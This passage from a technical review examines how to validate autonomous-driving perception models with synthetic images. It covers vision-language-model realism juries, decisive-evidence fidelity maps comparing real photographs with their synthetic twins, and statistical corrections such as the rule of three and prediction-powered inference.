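For rare cases, a large distance may mean that an image is unrealistic or only that it is rare, because real photographs of unusual things also lie far from the average. The measure also requires real images of the condition, which the tester may not have.

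### Perplexity of the caption

None of these measures directly tests whether a situation could occur. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that synthetic driving data still lacks standard measures of causal plausibility and long-tail coverage. Sivakumar and colleagues use a perplexity filter as a substitute, but it runs before the image is generated, so it can't detect the generator's errors.

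Perplexity also averages over the words in a caption, so one surprising word raises it less in a long caption than in a short one. Suppose a caption contains one word with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and every other word has a probability of 1 in 20. A five-word caption then has a perplexity of about 110 and fails the filter, which has a limit of 80. A 20-word caption has a perplexity of about 31 and passes. The Goldilocks method lengthens its captions with every edit, so the filter may be least effective on the strangest scenes.

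### A jury for fog, rain, snow and night

A tester can also show the image to several vision-language models and count how many classify it as realistic. In March 2026, Ruck and colleagues at the London company Advai used this method to compare ways of changing the weather or time of day in road scenes.

ACDC is a driving dataset that contains real photographs of clear days, fog, rain, snow and night. Six methods edited 40 of the clear-day photographs to show each of the other four conditions. Two of the methods, imgaug and albumentations, are rule-based and apply fixed operations, such as lowering the contrast or adding noise. The other four are the generative editors GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen Image Edit Plus and Flux Kontext.

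GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each edited image with its original. They were told to accept the edit only if the condition looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. Each method received about 480 verdicts. The three models also judged 40 real photographs of each condition, and the researchers treat those results as a practical ceiling. The table shows the percentage of favourable verdicts. Figures marked "about" are derived from the study's totals.

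| Images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 99.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Qwen | 97.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini | 92.4 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 91.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Flux Kontext | 73.9 | about 66 | 92.5 | 17.6 | 62.6 |
| imgaug | 61.7 | about 19 | about 8 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| albumentations | 64.2 | about 17 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 24.2 |

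The judges accepted images from the best generative method, Qwen, about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based one, imgaug. Fog was the easiest condition for the rule-based methods because lowering the contrast partly imitates it. They did badly on snow and night, which require changes to surfaces and lighting throughout the scene. Flux usually failed at night because it made the pictures too dark to see anything.

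All three judges favoured the generative methods, but the 3.6-fold difference in acceptance rates depends on which judges are included. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much stricter than the others, accepting 85.0% of Qwen's images and 1.3% of imgaug's, a ratio of more than 60. The other two judges accepted 99.7% and 38.9% on average, a ratio of about 2.6.

The real photographs' scores are also an imperfect ceiling. Qwen's snow scored higher than real snow, but only by one verdict out of 120. The judges saw each real photograph on its own and only had to decide whether the condition was convincing. They saw each edited image alongside the original, with instructions that described it as an augmentation. Gemini accepted 99.4% of the real photographs and 43.8% of the edited ones. It may have detected flaws that the other judges missed, or it may have been stricter because the instructions identified the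 images as edited. Testing it on real photographs with the instructions used for edited images would help to separate the two explanations. Some of the real photographs may also show only light rain or patchy snow, which is harder to recognise than the heavy weather that image editors tend to produce.

Unrealistic appearance was the only reason for 97.5% of imgaug's rejections, whereas changes to the scene, such as the vanished vehicles, were the only reason for 66.7% of Qwen's and 74.0% of GPT-Image-1's. Qwen's figure is rough because it had only 25 rejections. Still, changes to the scene are a greater concern for testers than poor fog, because they are harder to notice and can alter the correct answer.

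### Where the jury and the distances disagreed

Ruck and colleagues also measured how far each edited image was from real images of the same condition. On average, the generative methods again did better than the rule-based ones, but some individual results were absurd. Flux's almost black night pictures had relative distances of 92 to 142, while pictures from Gemini and Qwen with visible streets and lit lamps, which all three judges accepted, had distances of 337 to 406. Real night photographs averaged 2.0. One rule-based rain picture had a bluish tint but no visible rain, yet its distance of −2.4 put it closer to the target than real rain photographs, which averaged 0.2.

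The researchers examined such cases and concluded that the jury was the better guide. They are probably right about the black pictures, but they chose and inspected the examples themselves. They acknowledge the lack of independent human raters as a limitation. They cite other work on image editing in which models' judgments correlated strongly with people's, but warn that this may not hold for weather in road scenes.

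Newer models have also replaced the editors and judges in the study. More recent tests use editors such as GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, so the study's acceptance rates are out of date. Image editors probably still have an advantage over simple filters, but newer ones may still delete vehicles. The study measured only how the images look, not how a driving model responds to them.

### Can a generator draw what it has rarely seen?

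A more basic objection is that generators are trained on few examples of rare cases. A generator prompted for a rare case may therefore produce something closer to the ordinary version, and a judge trained on similar images may rate it as realistic.

Good evidence supports the first half of this objection. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared how often visual concepts appear in real and generated images, and found larger mismatches for concepts that are rare in real images. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) shows a more dangerous example. A driving world model generates video of the next few seconds from a camera image and the car's planned path. The researchers gave two such models images from just before real crashes. Every original clip ended in a collision, but the models often generated video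 without one, because they had learned from recordings in which nearly every risky moment ends safely.

A new model that was also trained on accident videos anticipated crashes better. This suggests that missing data was at least part of the problem, although the researchers also changed the training method to give more weight to other road users. The models had to predict the crash from input that didn't mention it, which is harder than generating a crash on request.

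Judges have a similar bias. Alzahrani and colleagues showed 16 vision-language models 554 pairs of images, one ordinary and one with an unusual number of some part. On average, the models counted the part correctly in 91.6% of the ordinary images and 49.5% of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered images, the models gave the usual number, more often when a part was missing than when one was added. Warning them that some images were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. The study left out the largest commercial models, which may do better, and progress has been fast. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), an earlier set of models averaged 2.12% accuracy when counting the legs of animals with an extra leg.

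A judge with this bias could also reject correct images. For example, if the generator correctly draws a dog with three legs, the judge may count four, and the filter would then remove an image the tester wanted.

Judges also sometimes accept an ordinary image when the prompt asked for an altered one. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, asked generators to draw scenes in which a law of nature had changed. In early trials, one of their two judges, a Qwen model, gave high scores to some images that still looked ordinary, so the researchers instructed it to search for flaws. In the final study, both judges still agreed with people less on altered scenes than on ordinary ones.

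### How far recombination goes

The usual reply is that a generator doesn't need training images of a rare scene if it has training images of the parts. Trees and roads are both common in photographs, so the generator may be able to combine them correctly even if its training data contains hardly any images of a tree lying across a road.

Lei and colleagues tested recombination with 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together and a matching set of common pairs. Ten open models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 out of 1 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. The scores came from a vision-language model and have the weaknesses already described, but they suggest that recombination usually works and fails noticeably more often for rare pairs.

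Combining concepts in one image works less well when one of them is rare. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) paired six concepts of different frequency and found that success rose with the frequency of the concepts, although the test used only 75 captions. A common object can also suppress an unusual feature. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a dolphin with thorns. The generator can draw dolphins and thorns separately, but when asked for both it tends to produce an ordinary dolphin and may leave the thorns out.

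Generators have much more trouble with consequences that the prompt doesn't spell out. In the main test by Lei and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro, one of the strongest generators, scored 0.95 on ordinary scenes, 0.67 when a law of nature changed and the prompt described the visible result, and 0.59 when the prompt gave only the new law. The open model FLUX.2-dev scored 0.81, 0.42 and 0.26. These scenes are impossible rather than rare, so the test is harder than most testers need. But real rare events have consequences too. A burst water main leaves mud, stranded cars and diverted traffic, and a tester who wants these in the picture should probably ask for each one.

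A few real examples can help a generator produce realistic rare cases. Sinha and colleagues describe a system that adds manufacturing defects to photographs of undamaged surfaces. Better prompts alone produced defects that looked plausible but didn't match those on the real parts, so the generator also had to learn from a small set of real defects. *M4World* (2026) adapts a driving generator with a few real clips to produce clips of a truck carrying trees, and reports that training on these synthetic clips helped a detector find more such trucks.

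Both examples concern training data. Testing has an additional difficulty when only a few real clips of a rare case exist, because a tester who uses them all to adapt the generator has none left to check its images against.

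## Whether a model uses the same evidence in real and synthetic scenes

A driving model can steer correctly through a realistic synthetic street while relying on different parts of the image than it would in a real one. Suppose it steers the same way in a photograph and its synthetic version, but follows the lane markings in the photograph and the kerb in the synthetic version. If a tester then covers the synthetic lane markings with snow, the model will still steer correctly, but it will lose its lane on a real road where snow hides the markings.

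*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model turns left in both versions of a scene but reacts to a pedestrian in the photograph and to a road sign in the synthetic image. The paper proposes a way to detect such differences by comparing a photograph with its synthetic twin, an image meant to show the same scene from the same viewpoint.

### Four levels of comparison

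| Level | What the tester compares | Why a match can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The two images | A difference too small to notice can change the output |
| Outputs | The model's two answers | The same answer can have different causes |
| Internal features | Activity in the network's middle layers | Many features have little effect on the answer |
| Decisive evidence | The parts of each image that most affect the answer | The method for finding those parts may be unreliable |

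Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, defined the first three levels, and Safaei and colleagues added the fourth. All four definitions have the same form. A synthetic image x_s passes if there is a real image x_r of the described scene for which

D(h(x_s), h(x_r)) ≤ ε

Here h(x) is whatever the tester compares, such as the pixels or the model's output, D is a distance and ε is the tolerance. A loose description, such as "a car ahead in the rain", makes the test easier to pass because many real images fit it.

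If no pixel change smaller than r can move the model's output by more than a set tolerance, then a synthetic image within r of a real one must produce the same output to within that tolerance. Adversarial examples show that r can be tiny, so a photorealistic image may still differ from the real one by more than r, in which case similar pixels do not guarantee similar outputs.

### Differences that matter for safety

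Requiring identical outputs can be too strict. If a detector finds a car 200 metres away in the photograph but misses it in the synthetic image, the difference may not matter to a slow-moving vehicle. Cheng and colleagues therefore define safety-aware fidelity, which requires agreement only where an error would be dangerous. For automatic braking, this might include a nearby car but not a distant one. The two images also match if the detector misses the nearby car in both, because the synthetic test has reproduced a dangerous error that the detector makes on the real image.

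The researchers tested the idea on 90 photographs of real road scenes from the KITTI dataset. They made three synthetic versions of each photograph, one restyled to look like the CARLA simulator and two redrawn by a diffusion model from the photograph's outlines or depths. They then counted the large objects that a detector found in either the photograph or its synthetic version but not in both. After they adjusted contrast, brightness and sharpness to minimise these mismatches, a detector called FCOS had 105 mismatches on the CARLA-style images and 230 on the images drawn from depths.

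Ignoring small objects reduced the lowest mismatch count on the CARLA-style images from 462 to 215 for Faster R-CNN, but only from 112 to 105 for FCOS. In six of the nine combinations of detector and image type, the best settings for large objects differed from the best settings for all objects. But the researchers tried 125 settings on the same 90 images they used to measure the results, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

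The researchers acknowledge that size is also a crude measure of danger. A child 20 metres away takes up less of the picture than a lorry 60 metres away. The total also combines two errors with different consequences. When the detector misses an object only in the photograph, the synthetic test fails to reveal a danger, whereas a miss only in the synthetic image is a false alarm.

### Mapping the decisive evidence

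To find the decisive evidence, Safaei and colleagues look for the smallest change to an image that would alter the model's output. The first version of their method replaced parts of the image with plausible filler. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, November 2026) used a version that changes the pixels directly.

They first summarise the model's output as a single number, s(x). For a steering model, this is the predicted steering value. For a model that marks the drivable area or the lane lines, it is the average probability that a pixel belongs to the marked class. The target s* is 0.1 above or below the original value. The search then adjusts the image x′, starting from the original x, to minimise

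(s(x′) − s*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

The first term moves the output towards the target, and the second keeps the change small. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckled changes. The weights w and λ set the balance.

Of all the images produced during the search, the method keeps the one with the smallest change that moved the output at least 80% of the way to the target. If none did, it keeps the one that moved the output furthest. The evidence map M is the size of the change at each pixel, averaged over the three colours and then over the squares of a 16-by-16 grid. The distance between the maps of a real image x_r and its twin x_s is

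D = (1/256) · Σ (M_p(x_r) − M_p(x_s))²

where p runs over the 256 squares. The researchers call this decisive-feature fidelity, although a lower value means a better match.

The map shows where a small change has a large effect, which may differ from what the model normally relies on. The formula doesn't require the changed picture to look real, so the change may exploit faint patterns instead of altering a visible feature such as a lane marking, as in searches guided by an ordinary classifier.

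A map on its own doesn't say what to fix. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, therefore use a segmentation model to label each square as one of 19 classes, such as road or sky. They average the map over each class:

c_k = (sum of M over the squares of class k) / (number of squares of class k)

The concept-level distance is the average squared difference between the 19 values for the two images. If the sky matters more in the synthetic images, for example, a simulator's developers could start by improving the sky.

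They applied this to KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of KITTI's scenes in a game engine. For the steering model, terrain, walls and sky mattered more in the synthetic images than in the real ones, while traffic signs and trucks mattered less. The steering result is doubtful, however, because in a sample of 50 searches the output ended a median of 0.40 from its target, compared with a tolerance of 0.08. Many of the maps therefore show changes that did not have the requested effect. The searches for drivable area and lane lines came much closer to their targets.

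### The November 2026 benchmark

The November study compared 96 KITTI photographs with synthetic counterparts from ten diffusion generators. Each generator produced the scene from a Virtual KITTI map of its contents and was meant to match the Virtual KITTI picture, not the photograph. The researchers tested a steering model and the YOLOP network's outputs for drivable area and lane lines, keeping both models fixed.

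In the table, output agreement is 1 when the model gives the same output for the photograph and its twin. If the model usually used the same evidence when its outputs matched, output agreement would have a strong negative correlation with evidence distance.

| Measure | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output agreement | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Rank correlation with evidence distance, main scenes | +0.22 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
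| Rank correlation with evidence distance, held-out scenes | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| High apparent fidelity but high evidence mismatch, out of 960 | 163 | 116 | 147 |

Output agreement was almost unrelated to evidence distance in the 60 held-out pairs, which came from two scenes that the researchers had not used to train the generators. In the main scenes, pairs with better-matched steering outputs even tended to have slightly larger evidence distances. The difference in the models' internal features and a standard measure of how different images look to people were also only weakly related to evidence distance there.

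The last row totals 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8%). The researchers estimate that about 389 (13.5%) would occur if apparent fidelity and evidence mismatch were unrelated. The 37 extra cases are statistically significant, but the more useful finding is that high apparent fidelity did little to rule out a mismatch.

"High apparent fidelity" is also relative. It combines an image's rank for output agreement with its rank for resemblance to the Virtual KITTI picture, so a high-ranking image need not look like the photograph or produce the same output. For steering, an agreement score of 0.32 corresponds to an output difference of about 0.23, more than twice the 0.1 change used to find the evidence. Clear cases of a model giving the same output for a different reason are therefore less common in the benchmark than its headline result might suggest.

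Output agreement can mislead. One generator had the highest output agreement for drivable area, 0.58 compared with 0.38 for the baseline generator, but the researchers classified it as a failure. Its images had a structural similarity of only 0.25 to their targets, compared with 0.59 for the baseline.

The 96 main pairs come from only three scenes, and one scene supplies 54 of them, which is a serious limitation. The confidence intervals for the main correlations treat the pairs as independent, so they probably understate how much the results would vary on other roads. The held-out scenes come from the same dataset, Virtual KITTI.

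### A planted shortcut

A near-zero correlation could mean that the evidence maps are wrong, so Safaei and colleagues tested the method on a model with a known shortcut. They fine-tuned two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch in the top-left corner. In the first copy's images, the patch's brightness indicated the correct steering value and the road did not. In the second copy's images, the patch was uninformative, so the model had to use the road.

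On 60 new images, the researchers set the patch to match the original model's prediction. Both copies' outputs then agreed with the original's equally well, scoring 0.66, but their evidence maps differed. The map for the copy that used the patch was 2.1 times as far from the original model's map as the map for the copy that used the road.

The first copy's map also had 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance. But the patch covered only 4.9% of the image, so it held about 17% of the total weight. The other 83% fell elsewhere, even though the copy's steering hardly changed when the researchers varied the road. The map can reveal a shortcut, but much of it may highlight parts of the image that barely affect the copy's steering.

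This experiment was also an easy case because the patch was in a corner, away from the road. It compared different models on the same images, whereas the benchmark compares the same model on different images. A similar experiment did not work for drivable area or lane lines. An early attempt to plant a shortcut in the synthetic images themselves used a simplified version of the method, which showed no significant response.

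### How far to trust the maps

The researchers repeated the held-out comparison with a simpler explanation method, which uses the gradient to measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. If both methods measure the same thing, they should largely agree on which pairs have the greatest mismatch. Their rank correlation was 0.87 for drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines.

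This matters for the main result because an unreliable measure has a weak correlation with everything. In the standard formula,

r_observed = r_true · √(R_a · R_b)

where R_a and R_b are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose output agreement is perfectly reliable and the reliability of evidence distance for steering is 0.13, the correlation between the two methods. Even a perfect relationship would then show up as a correlation of only about 0.36. This is a rough calculation because it treats the two methods as equally good, with independent errors. But it shows that the near-zero results for steering and lane lines say little about the true relationship.

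The two methods probably disagree because they measure different things. Chance variation in the search is not the main cause. When the researchers repeated the search from five slightly different starting points, the average rank correlation between the maps was at least 0.82 for each model. After the researchers replaced all the model's trained weights with random values, the steering maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals, so part of each map reflects the picture rather than what the model has learned.

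The drivable-area results best support the claim that outputs and evidence can diverge, because both methods found only a weak relationship between them. But the distance for drivable area mainly reflected how strongly the image had to change, not where. Two maps that highlight the same places can be far apart if one is much stronger. Removing this effect gave similar correlations with output agreement. Appearance was more informative for drivable area, as images that looked more like their targets tended to have a smaller evidence distance, with a correlation of −0.41 on the held-out scenes.

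### Training generators to match the evidence

If the measure captures something important, developers might use it to improve their generators. In the December 2025 study, Safaei and colleagues reported some success after training a small network to adjust a generator's settings, such as contrast, blur and how closely it follows its instructions. On held-out images, the average evidence distance fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. For comparison, 95% of the pairs used to set the thresholds had distances below 0.087, 0.699 and 0.736 respectively, so only the steering improvement looks large.

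Some of the improvement may have come from also training the generator to match pixels and outputs, because the researchers compared the results with a generator they hadn't adjusted at all. For lane lines, training on outputs alone reduced the evidence distance slightly more.

Matching outputs may not be enough to ensure that a model uses the same evidence. For one pair of images in the same study, training on outputs reduced the error in drivable area by 74% but increased the evidence distance by 16%. Including the evidence measure in the training limited the increase to 7%.

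In November, Safaei and colleagues retrained the generators' weights and found no significant improvement for any of the three models. The largest estimated benefit was about a tenth of a standard deviation, though with 96 pairs they could have missed a modest effect. All three generators trained for the steering model failed visually, including one trained only to match outputs.

The two studies used different training methods and tests, so it is unclear why their results differ. One possible reason is that the November training used a shorter search with a larger target change to save computing time. This meant the generators were trained on a rougher version of the measure that the researchers later used to judge them.

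### Does a mismatch predict a real failure?

None of these studies tests whether a large evidence distance predicts failures on real roads. Safaei and colleagues say that a small distance does not establish safety. They propose using large distances to choose scenes for manual review, which is reasonable because each map takes about a second and checking the whole benchmark takes about 50 minutes.

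Research on simulated driving often doesn't check whether a model uses the same evidence in real and simulated scenes. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. They grouped the main measurements into sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, with no category for the evidence a model uses. Only 61 studies covered more than one of these groups. They argue that researchers should trace how a difference affects the car's behaviour and, in turn, the test result. Better images may leave behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result when a car is close to its braking limit.

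Two related studies connect a model's internal workings to its performance, but neither answers the question. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) replayed a robot arm's movements in reality and in simulation and compared the model's attention maps, which record how much weight it gives to each part of the picture. The maps had a similarity of 0.85 out of 1. The robot's progress on its tasks in simulation was also strongly correlated with its progress in reality, across nearly 800 pairs of runs. But the researchers did not test whether the simulation was less accurate when the attention maps differed more. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) proposed training a second model to predict steering errors from maps of influential pixels. It reported preliminary results but did not compare real scenes with synthetic ones.

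Comparing a model's outputs on a photograph and its synthetic twin already shows whether the synthetic image gives the right result for that scene. The evidence the model uses matters because it might predict what happens when the scene changes, so a direct test would have to include such changes. Researchers could measure the mismatch in evidence on ordinary scenes, then make the same change, such as covering the lane markings, on a test track and in its simulated copy. If the measure is useful, the real and simulated results should differ more often where the original mismatch was large. It should also predict these differences better than output agreement or appearance does.

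Counterfactual test images are harder to compare because a photograph with an added fallen tree usually has no matching real photograph. Safaei and colleagues say their measure is best suited to synthetic copies of real scenes, not to scenes that a tester has deliberately altered. The measure could still help testers check the control image, which should show the same scene as the source image. A large distance between the evidence maps for these two images would suggest that the generator had changed which evidence the model uses even before anyone added the tree. Once the tree is there, the maps should differ, and the tester would want to know whether the new evidence is on the tree.

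## From synthetic failures to a real failure rate

A driving model that fails on 12% of images with an added fallen tree may fail on a larger or smaller share of real images with fallen trees, and it almost certainly fails on far fewer than 12% of journeys. To turn a synthetic score into a real failure rate, a tester also needs real data on how often each situation occurs and how much the model's results differ between synthetic and real images.

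### Frequency times failure probability

If we sort journeys into situations that do not overlap, the total risk is

R = Σ p(s) · f(s)

where p(s) is the share of journeys in which situation s occurs and f(s) is the probability that the model fails when it does. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road in 1 of 100,000 journeys and the model fails on 30% of them. Thick fog occurs in 1 of 100 journeys and the model fails on 0.1% of those. Trees then cause 3 failures per million journeys and fog causes 10. A test on edited images would make trees look 300 times as dangerous, although fog causes more failures.

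Edited images can help estimate f(s) but not p(s), because the tester decided how many trees to add. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a similar product to find the most likely failure. It multiplies each test case's likelihood in normal operation by 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not, then picks the case with the largest product.

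The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to list. Editing more images of fallen trees says nothing about sinkholes.

### When nothing fails

A model that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

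The rule requires an enormous number of tests for rare disasters. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, concluded that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Smith (2018) quotes one of their examples in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system safety mailing list. To show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out on the same list that every software update may invalidate the earlier miles. Synthetic tests have an advantage here because testers can rerun them on each new version.

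The rule of three can also give an upper bound on the risk from unlisted situations. Suppose people review 3,000 randomly chosen journeys and everything in them fits a listed category. Then, with 95% confidence, unlisted situations occur in fewer than about 0.1% of journeys. The model might fail in every one of those journeys, which would add as many as 1,000 failures per million journeys to the 13 from trees and fog.

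### Thousands of edits, few scenes

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but edits of the same photograph share its road, light and camera. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests made by editing 30 scenes 100 times each. If the tests were independent, its failure rate on such images would be below about 0.1%. At the other extreme, if the scene alone determined whether the model fails, the tester would have only 30 independent results, and the limit would be about 10%.

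Even a weak correlation between results from the same scene matters. If the correlation is 0.05, the formula applied earlier to CoLT-Drive shows that the 3,000 tests are worth only about 500 independent ones, which raises the limit to roughly 0.6%. A tester who has seen no failures cannot estimate the correlation from the results, because every result is the same. Editing 1,000 scenes three times each is therefore safer than editing 30 scenes 100 times each.

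Taking source images from video creates a similar problem, because neighbouring frames may be almost identical. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) took three frames a second from drone videos and used an image generator to add debris to the roads. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling individual images, which treats the images as independent. Resampling whole videos would have been more cautious.

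### Correcting a synthetic score with real pairs

Suppose a model fails on 12% of 5,000 independent synthetic tests. The tester also has 100 real images, each with a synthetic twin of the same scene. The model fails on 15 of the real images and 10 of the twins, so the synthetic images understate the failure rate by about 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%

Its precision depends on how often the model passes one twin and fails the other. The totals of 15 and 10 are compatible with different numbers of disagreements:

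| Result, out of 100 pairs | 7 disagreements | 13 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on both | 9 | 6 |
| Fails only on the real image | 6 | 9 |
| Fails only on the synthetic image | 1 | 4 |
| Passes both | 84 | 81 |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 2.6 points | 3.6 points |

If D is the share of pairs that disagree, g is the gap of 0.05 and s is the synthetic failure rate of 0.12, then

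SE² = (D − g²)/100 + s(1 − s)/5,000

The 100 real images alone give an estimated failure rate of 15%, with a standard error of 3.6 points. With seven disagreements, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 183 real images, but with 13, the synthetic tests add no precision.

More synthetic images would barely reduce the remaining uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from the 100 pairs. With an unlimited number of synthetic images, the standard error for seven disagreements would still round to 2.6 points.

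Without the pairs, the tester would have a precise figure that might be wrong. The standard error of the synthetic score is 0.5 points, but that covers only chance variation among synthetic images, not the gap between synthetic and real. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, for example, Dolgov (2026) used synthetic images to set error margins for a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a single image. The margins should have included the true orientation 90% of the time. On real images of a satellite mock-up, they included it only 9% to 15% of the time under a sun lamp and 21% to 38% under softer light.

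The correction works only if the 100 scenes are a random sample of the situations in the 5,000 tests, and those situations match those in which the model will be used. If the larger set has a higher share of night scenes, for example, the difference between 12% and 10% may come from those extra scenes, and the corrected estimate will be too high.

Real photographs that match edited images are also hard to obtain. A tester could photograph a road with a real obstacle, remove the obstacle, photograph the road again, and use the image editor to add the obstacle back to the second photograph. This is practical for a cardboard box but less so for a mudslide, which is hard to remove.

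### Choosing how much to trust the synthetic tests

The calculation above is a simple case of prediction-powered inference. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the general idea as using a small real dataset to estimate and correct the bias of a much larger synthetic one. An older technique, control variates, gives the synthetic results an adjustable weight β:

estimate = real average + β · (average of the extra synthetic tests − average of the synthetic twins)

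With β = 1, this is the correction above, and with β = 0 it ignores the synthetic tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the best choice of β gives a variance of

(1/n) · (1 − N/(N + n) · ρ²) · Var(real)

for n pairs and N extra synthetic tests, where ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic results in the pairs. Since ρ is squared, a moderate correlation helps much less than a high one. With unlimited synthetic tests, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%.

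In the example with 13 disagreements, the correlation is 0.42 and the best weight is about 0.49. With that weight, the estimate becomes 16% and its standard error falls from 3.6 to 3.2 percentage points, so the synthetic tests are slightly useful, provided the tester gives them less than full weight.

### Variance reductions in practice

In Sim2Val, NVIDIA researchers used a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives, so each real drive had a simulated counterpart. They estimated averages such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. In a second experiment, they estimated how closely a four-legged robot followed speed commands.

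In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of the objects from photographs and repeated the real trials in simulation. The table shows how the benefit depended on the correlation.

| What the researchers tested | Real tests with twins | Extra simulated tests | Correlation | Benefit |
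|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at intersections | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | Variance down 82.9% |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Variance down 0.3% |
| Robot arm, first control program | 60 | 700 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, second program, four starting positions | 60 | about 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, second program, three starting positions | 60 | about 2,100 | −0.05 | None |

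The researchers would have needed 807 real drives instead of 138 to match the precision of the result for intersections. But this is a favourable case, because the simulator copied each drive and the measure was an average distance. Dangerous events may be harder to predict. Another Sim2Val experiment used a simpler simulation to predict how often a more elaborate one would bring a car within a second of a collision at intersections. The correlation was only about 0.43, so even unlimited runs of the simpler simulation would remove at most 18% of the variance.

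The last two rows of the table concern the same robot and control program. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the remaining trials were more alike, and the simulator could not predict the small differences between them. A correlation measured on varied tests may therefore disappear within one kind of situation.

Badithela and colleagues handled dependence well in the first robot arm experiment by averaging each object's results over five starting positions, so that each object counted once. Their choice of objects is less satisfactory, because the extra simulated objects came from online libraries, while the theory requires them to come from the same population as the real ones. The researchers removed objects with no real counterpart, but the rest could still be easier or harder to grasp on average than the real ones.

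They also warn that the control variate method can produce overly narrow intervals from few pairs. When they tested the method with one simulator setting in place of reality, its intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulated tests grew.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for exact twins. It trained a network on earlier and new tests to predict a driving model's error from the scene, then corrected the predictions with new test results. Training partly on results from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15% to 20%. In another experiment, with a simulator standing in for the real world, results from five earlier versions of a driving model reduced the variance of the estimate for the latest version by 38.4%. Old or biased data can train the network, but the scenes in the final estimate must come from the conditions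 in which the car will drive.

Prediction-powered inference can also reduce the number of real photographs that need labels. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They used each classifier's confidence as a guess at its accuracy, then corrected the guess with the labelled images. The resulting estimates were as precise as those from using about 50% more labelled images alone. All the photographs were real, so the result does not show how well the method would work with edited images.

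The tester may have no real examples of the rare situation. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes using related tasks to estimate the gap between real and synthetic results. By this reasoning, a tester could measure the gap for traffic cones and cardboard boxes and apply it to fallen trees. But the gap can vary greatly between similar tasks. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) tested lists of possible labels for ImageNet photographs. When only synthetic images determined the lists' length, the lists included the correct label for 99.9% of barracouta photographs, 86.2% of American robin photographs and 0.1% of admiral butterfly photographs.

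### Weighting tests by how common they are

A tester who samples situations at their natural frequency will spend most of their time on easy ones. Importance sampling means testing dangerous situations more often and giving each of those results less weight to compensate. If situation s makes up a share p(s) of real driving and a share q(s) of the tests, each failure in it counts as p(s)/q(s) failures.

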